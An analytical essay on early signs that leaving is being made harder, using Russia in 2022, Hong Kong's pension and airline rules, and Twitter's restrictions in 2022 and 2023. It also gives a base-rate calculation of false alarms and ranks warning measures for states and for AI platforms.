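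On 21 September Putin announced the mobilisation of reservists. Searches for how to leave Russia had already risen before his address, according to the Indian news site The Quint. The Moscow Times' *Flights Abroad Sell Out, Stocks Plunge on Putin's ‘Partial’ Mobilization* (2022) reported that that day's flights from Moscow to the capitals of Georgia, Turkey and Armenia sold out within minutes of the address. The German broadcaster DW found one-way fares to Turkey at almost 70,000 rubles, up from about 22,000 a week earlier. The Quint reported a much larger rise for Saturday flights to Istanbul, from about $350 to $4,735. Such figures depend heavily on which seats are left, so CEPR's comparison of the same flights, which found a rise of about 110%, is more reliable.

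Departures surged next. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Sources* (2022) cites anonymous sources who said that the FSB, Russia's security service, had counted 260,000 men leaving and wanted to close the borders. SBS's *Kremlin yet to make decision on Russian border closure* mentions reports of a 48-hour queue at the only road crossing into Georgia. In Meduza's *Men of mobilization age will be barred from leaving Russia after ‘referendums’* (2022), two sources close to the presidential administration predicted a general ban. They expected men to need an enlistment office's permission to leave once the votes in occupied Ukraine ended on 27 September.

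Russia never imposed the general ban. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia to close borders for citizens subject to mobilisation on 26 September* (2022) quoted a Moscow airport source who expected a narrower measure, in which border guards would receive lists of people to stop. This was closer to what happened, as the law of April 2023 created the draft register, which blocks men individually.

### Hong Kong from 2019 to 2021

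In Hong Kong, early signs of emigration appeared in paperwork. Mass protests against an extradition bill began in June 2019, and applications for police certificates of no criminal record, which many countries require from immigrants, rose by more than a third that year. Beijing imposed a national security law on the city in June 2020. In the year to mid-2021, about 89,000 more residents left than arrived, up from about 21,000 the year before, although the pandemic also kept some from coming home.

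China and Hong Kong added new barriers after Britain opened a visa route on 31 January 2021 for people with British National (Overseas) status. Britain had offered that status to Hong Kong residents before the handover to China in 1997. As a countermeasure, China and Hong Kong stopped recognising the BN(O) passport, according to The Standard's *BNO visa can't be used to withdraw MPF funds early*. On 10 March, the MPFA, which regulates Hong Kong's compulsory pensions, announced that savers could not use the passport or the visa to support an early withdrawal (MPFA, 2021).

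People who leave Hong Kong for good can normally withdraw their pensions if they declare that they will not return and prove that they may live elsewhere. By July 2021, emigrants in Britain were reporting refusals, according to *Banks accused of Beijing-backed asset grab* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021). The regulator defends the refusals by saying that applicants must follow the law and that Britain broke a promise not to give BN(O) holders the right to live there (*Hong Kong pensions body slams the Wall Street Journal*, Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). That defence is weaker for emigrants who have since gained permanent residence in Britain. *Hong Kongers with settled status in the UK still denied access*, a briefing by the campaign group Hong Kong Watch, reports that they are still being refused and estimates that £3.4 billion is being withheld.

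Total withdrawals would not have revealed the problem. Departing residents withdrew $378 million from their pensions in the third quarter of 2022, according to a Reuters report to which MPFA (2022) responded. One group got nothing, but the total kept growing because emigrants with other proof of residence could still get their money.

In April 2021 Hong Kong's legislature also gave the immigration director power to stop airlines from carrying particular passengers. The city's Bar Association warned that the wording could let the government stop residents from leaving. The government answered that it would use the power only on flights into Hong Kong, to keep out illegal immigrants. The power took effect that August, and there is no known case of its use against a departing resident. A measure based on rules would have fallen, while a count of people stopped at the airport would have stayed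 at zero.

### Twitter in 2022 and 2023

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022. By the end of November, Mastodon, a rival made up of many independently run servers, had grown from about 300,000 monthly users to 2.5 million. People leaving Twitter put their new Mastodon addresses in their Twitter profiles. Free tools searched the profiles of everyone a user followed and listed those who had moved. The tools depended on Twitter's programming interface, which let outside software read its data.

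Twitter began blocking links to many Mastodon servers on 15 December. Three days later it banned accounts from promoting several rivals, including Mastodon, Facebook and Instagram. Users protested, and Twitter withdrew the rule within about a day. On 12 January 2023 it cut off popular third-party apps such as Tweetbot without notice, and a week later it changed its developer rules to forbid them. These apps had let people use Twitter without its own app, which was a form of partial exit.

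On 2 February Twitter announced that free access to its data would end a week later. After delays, it published new plans in late March. The free plan was mostly for posting, and even limited reading cost $100 a month. That was a serious obstacle for volunteers who ran free tools for finding contacts. Users could download their own archives throughout, so a measure of data export alone would not have changed.

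Twitter had other reasons for these decisions. Third-party apps did not show its advertisements, and selling data brought in money the company badly needed. Of the three, only the link ban was plainly made mainly to make leaving harder.

| Measure | Russia | Hong Kong | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs that people plan to leave | Searches rise just before 21 September 2022 | Requests for police certificates rise in 2019 | No clear record |
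| Departures | Surge from 21 September 2022 | Rise in 2020 and 2021 | Surge in November 2022 |
| Limits on what leavers can take | March 2022 | March 2021 | February and March 2023 |
| Limits on leaving itself | April 2023 | April 2021 | December 2022 |

In each case, the rise in departures came before the limits on leaving itself. Limits on what people could take with them came before the main surge in Russia, but after it began in Hong Kong and on Twitter. Three cases cannot establish a rule, especially when all three are well known because leaving became harder or seemed about to. They leave out places where many people left and no restrictions followed, and places where leaving became impossible without anyone paying much attention.

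### What declines first when a country becomes more autocratic

In *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022) examined the order in which political freedoms declined, using all 69 completed episodes between 1900 and 2021 in which a democracy became substantially less democratic. They compared 31 indicators in pairs, and if one was higher than the other for most of an episode, they inferred that it had declined later. The power of courts and parliaments to check the government generally declined first, followed by the media and civil society, and then elections. In countries with long democratic experience, freedom of expression and civil society tended to decline earlier than elsewhere.

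None of the 31 indicators measures freedom of movement, so the study cannot show where exit falls in the order. But weaker courts may make leaving harder before any travel rule changes, because someone under an exit ban has less chance of overturning it.

The order is uncertain. *The would-be autocrats' toolkit* (van Lit and van Ham, 2025) cites two other studies in which decline most often started with the media, civil society and civil liberties. V-Dem's publicity on AlphaGalileo, *Restrictions to freedom of expression as democracy loses ground*, also describes freedom of expression as often the first target.

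Some of the disagreement may arise because Sato and colleagues compare levels rather than changes. Suppose courts score 2 throughout an episode while elections fall from 4 to 3. Under this method, courts would count as declining first because their score is always lower, although only elections declined. Morrison, Lundstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Chains in episodes of democratization*, avoid this problem by measuring how far each indicator has moved from its starting point. They also include freedom of movement, but they study autocracies that are becoming freer. Elections and freedom of association most often improve early in those episodes. We can't infer from this what a government takes away first, since a ruler may restore freedoms in a different order from the one in which they were lost.

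Recent trends weakly suggest that freedom of movement is not usually among the first freedoms governments restrict. Government censorship of the media tops the V-Dem Institute's list of the 20 indicators that fell in the most countries between 2015 and 2025, and freedom of movement is not on the list. Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline* (2026) finds the sharpest falls over two decades in personal expression (17%), media freedom (15%) and due process (15%). This evidence is weak because the figures measure how widespread or deep each decline was, not when it began.

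The Cato Institute's *Human Freedom Index 2025* (2025) reports a notable fall in freedom of movement since the pandemic. An average can fall because of moderate declines in many countries, whereas V-Dem counts only countries with a large and statistically clear drop. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) calls 2020 the worst single year for freedom, because of arbitrary and violent restrictions on movement. Many governments later lifted their restrictions, so a sharp fall in a movement score that year did not reliably predict a lasting loss of the freedom to leave.

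### Do prices and queues move before laws?

Russia offers some support for this hypothesis. Fares rose before the limits on money in 2022, and queues formed at the Georgian border seven months before the draft register became law. Prices change quickly because thousands of people act on what they expect without waiting for an official announcement.

But the fares in September rose mostly after Putin had announced the mobilisation, and in response to it. They rose before the government restricted exit, but they were a poor guide to the form the restrictions would take, since many people expected a general closure and got a selective ban.

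Prices also won't reflect restrictions that affect few people. China's approval system for AI specialists could not noticeably change the price of a flight from Beijing, because the people it covers buy a tiny share of the seats. The hypothesis is therefore plausible for restrictions that large numbers of people expect, but weak for secret or narrowly targeted ones.

### Do bans on selected people come before general ones?

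China's controls on AI specialists began as advice, became a requirement, and then expanded to cover some executives' families. Once a government has built lists and trained border officers to use them, it can easily add more names. So people outside the targeted group have reason to watch how that group is treated.

In an emergency, governments can impose a general exit ban without first trying it on a smaller group. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded, Ukraine barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving. From March 2020 until November 2021, Australia barred its citizens from going abroad without an exemption.

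Selective bans don't usually become general. Very few of the 55 or more governments that restrict their critics' movement stop nearly everyone from leaving, because most of them want only a selective ban. A new selective ban is therefore a useful warning that it may be extended to more people, but a poor predictor of a closed border.

### Do technical barriers come before users stop switching?

A company can make exporting data harder long before its switching rate changes, because most users discover a barrier only when they try to leave. Suppose 2% of an assistant's users try to leave each month, and the company breaks its export tool in January. By the end of March, only about 6% of users will have run into the problem, and some will blame themselves. A tester who moves an account every month would find the problem within weeks.

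Twitter's history does not fit the hypothesis well. Mastodon's monthly users peaked around the start of December 2022, before the link ban, and had fallen to roughly 1.8 million by early January, before Twitter cut off the third-party apps. Many people had probably found that too few of their friends had moved. The monthly figures mix new arrivals with people who give up and go back, so they can't show exactly when switching slowed.

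There is even less evidence about AI services. Providers already return encrypted reasoning that rivals cannot read, but no study seems to have measured whether developers switch less as a result. The argument that testing would reveal a barrier sooner than switching rates would is strong, but no one has tested whether barriers are what usually stops people from switching.

### Can a rise in departures be the warning?

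Departures from East Germany surged in the summer of 1961, just before the Wall went up, and Mastodon grew just before Twitter banned links to it. Leaders may close an exit because too many people are using it, so a rise in departures is not always a sign of freedom.

Most surges in departures do not end with the government restricting exit. Millions of people have left Venezuela since 2015, and the government has not closed the border to stop them. In Ukraine, the restriction came before the surge. The government banned men from leaving on the first day of the war, before most refugees had crossed the border.

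The game between the citizen and the government suggests refining the hypothesis, because a government has most reason to act when it is losing people it needs. The FSB reportedly wanted to close the borders because it was counting departing men who could have fought, and East Germany was losing workers. A useful measure would therefore count departures by age and occupation. If the number of engineers or young men leaving doubles, that may be a more serious warning than a larger rise among pensioners.

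### How often would a warning be wrong?

Even a good indicator gives mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose a country has a 2% chance each year of closing its exits, and a signal appears before 70% of closures but also in 10% of years when no closure follows. In 1,000 such years, we would expect 20 closures, 14 of them preceded by a signal, and 98 false alarms. Only 14 of the 112 signals, or 12.5%, would be followed by a closure.

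| Signals | Years with a closure | Years without one | Chance of closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None required | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| One | 14 | 98 | 12.5% |
| Two independent signals | 9.8 | 9.8 | 50% |
| Two related signals | 12.6 | 58.8 | 18% |

A second signal with the same accuracy raises the chance of a closure to 50% if the two are independent, meaning that once we know whether a closure is coming, knowing one signal doesn't help us predict the other. The second signal would appear in 70% of the 14 years with a closure and 10% of the 98 false alarms. Both come to 9.8, so a closure would follow half the time when both signals appear.

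Real signals are rarely independent. The last row assumes that when one signal appears, the other appears 90% of the time if a closure is coming and 60% of the time if it isn't. Seeing the second signal then raises the chance of closure from 12.5% to only about 18%. A person who treated the signals as independent would estimate the risk at nearly three times its real level.

Russia in September 2022 shows how signals become related. The mobilisation caused the rise in fares, the queues and the departures, so they were largely three measurements of one shock. Several news outlets predicted a general closure of the border, but they relied on anonymous officials who may have heard the same rumour. The signals also affected one another. SBS reports that talk of a closure added to the turmoil, which probably sent more people to the border. The number of departures also gave the FSB a reason to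 want a closure.

Measures with different causes and sources are more likely to provide independent evidence. A lawyer's records of refused passports and the street price of dollars would make a better pair than fares and queues, although a political crisis could still affect both.

A 12.5% risk can justify cheap preparation. Someone who spends $200 on renewing her passport comes out ahead on average if having it would save her more than $1,600 if there were a closure. The same warning would rarely justify selling her house. People could tolerate many false alarms if they responded only in ways that were cheap and easy to undo.

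### Comparing and ranking the measures

Each delay in the table is the time between a change and when an outsider could first know about it. The entries on false alarms and falsification are judgements based on the cases, because nobody appears to have tested these measures against a large set of closures.

| Measure | Delay | Frequency | False alarms | Ease of falsification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
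| **For a state** | | | | |
| Searches, fares and queues | Minutes to days | Continuous | Many, including holidays and cancelled flights | Hard |
| Street price of foreign currency | Hours to days | Daily | Many, because most currency crises leave borders open | Hard |
| Limits on moving money | Days for a published rule | Whenever rules change | Some, mainly in financial crises | Easy, by refusing transfers without a new rule |
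| Refused passports and departures | Days to months | Irregular | Few | Easy to conceal |
| Number of people leaving | Weeks to years | Monthly at best | Many | Easy to withhold |
| Expert scores | About 3 to 15 months | Yearly | Few outside emergencies | Hard |
| **For an AI platform** | | | | |
| Terms and prices for outside software | Days | Whenever they change | Some, when costs rise | Easy, by slowing access without changing the terms |
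| Test moves of real accounts | Up to a month | Monthly | Few | Hard if testers use ordinary accounts |
| Exit drills | Up to a year | Yearly | Few | Fairly easy, by choosing a simple task |
| Customers moving to rivals | Weeks | Monthly | Many, including new product launches | Fairly easy, by counting inactive accounts |

Published indices of capital controls would move much later than the rules they record. One index dates most changes to the day, but its data end in 2022.

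In the false-alarm calculation, raising detection from 70% to 100% would increase the chance that a signal is right only from 12.5% to 17%. Reducing false alarms from 10% to 2% instead would increase it to 42%. A measure with few false alarms should therefore rank high even if it is slower, as long as it still leaves time to act.

| Rank | State | AI platform |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refused passports and departures, by group | Test moves of real accounts |
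| 2 | Limits on moving money | Terms and prices for outside software |
| 3 | Street price of foreign currency | Exit drills |
| 4 | Searches, fares and queues | Customers moving to rivals |
| 5 | Number of people leaving, by group | |
| 6 | Expert scores | |

In a state facing a sudden crisis, searches and fares would probably move first. They rank fourth because they often move too late to help. When Moscow's flights sold out within minutes, anyone who had waited for that signal had missed them. Under a government that tightens its controls quietly, refusals to let people leave would probably move first. The people refused have already lost that freedom, but their cases can warn others in similar jobs or of a similar age. Governments often keep such bans secret, so lawyers and support groups would have to pool their cases to collect this data.

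The first public sign on an AI platform would probably be a change in the terms or prices for outside software. Test moves rank higher because they would also detect unannounced changes. This ranking is less certain than the one for states because its main historical case is a social network whose users mostly lost contacts, while a business that leaves an AI provider mostly loses working systems.

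Even the best of these signals may come too late for a large organisation. Twitter gave a week's notice before the planned end of free data access and none before it cut off the third-party apps. Without a tested alternative, the insurer in the earlier example would need 24 weeks to replace its provider. A monthly test could show that leaving had become harder, but not early enough for the insurer to leave first, so it would need a replacement ready before any warning came.
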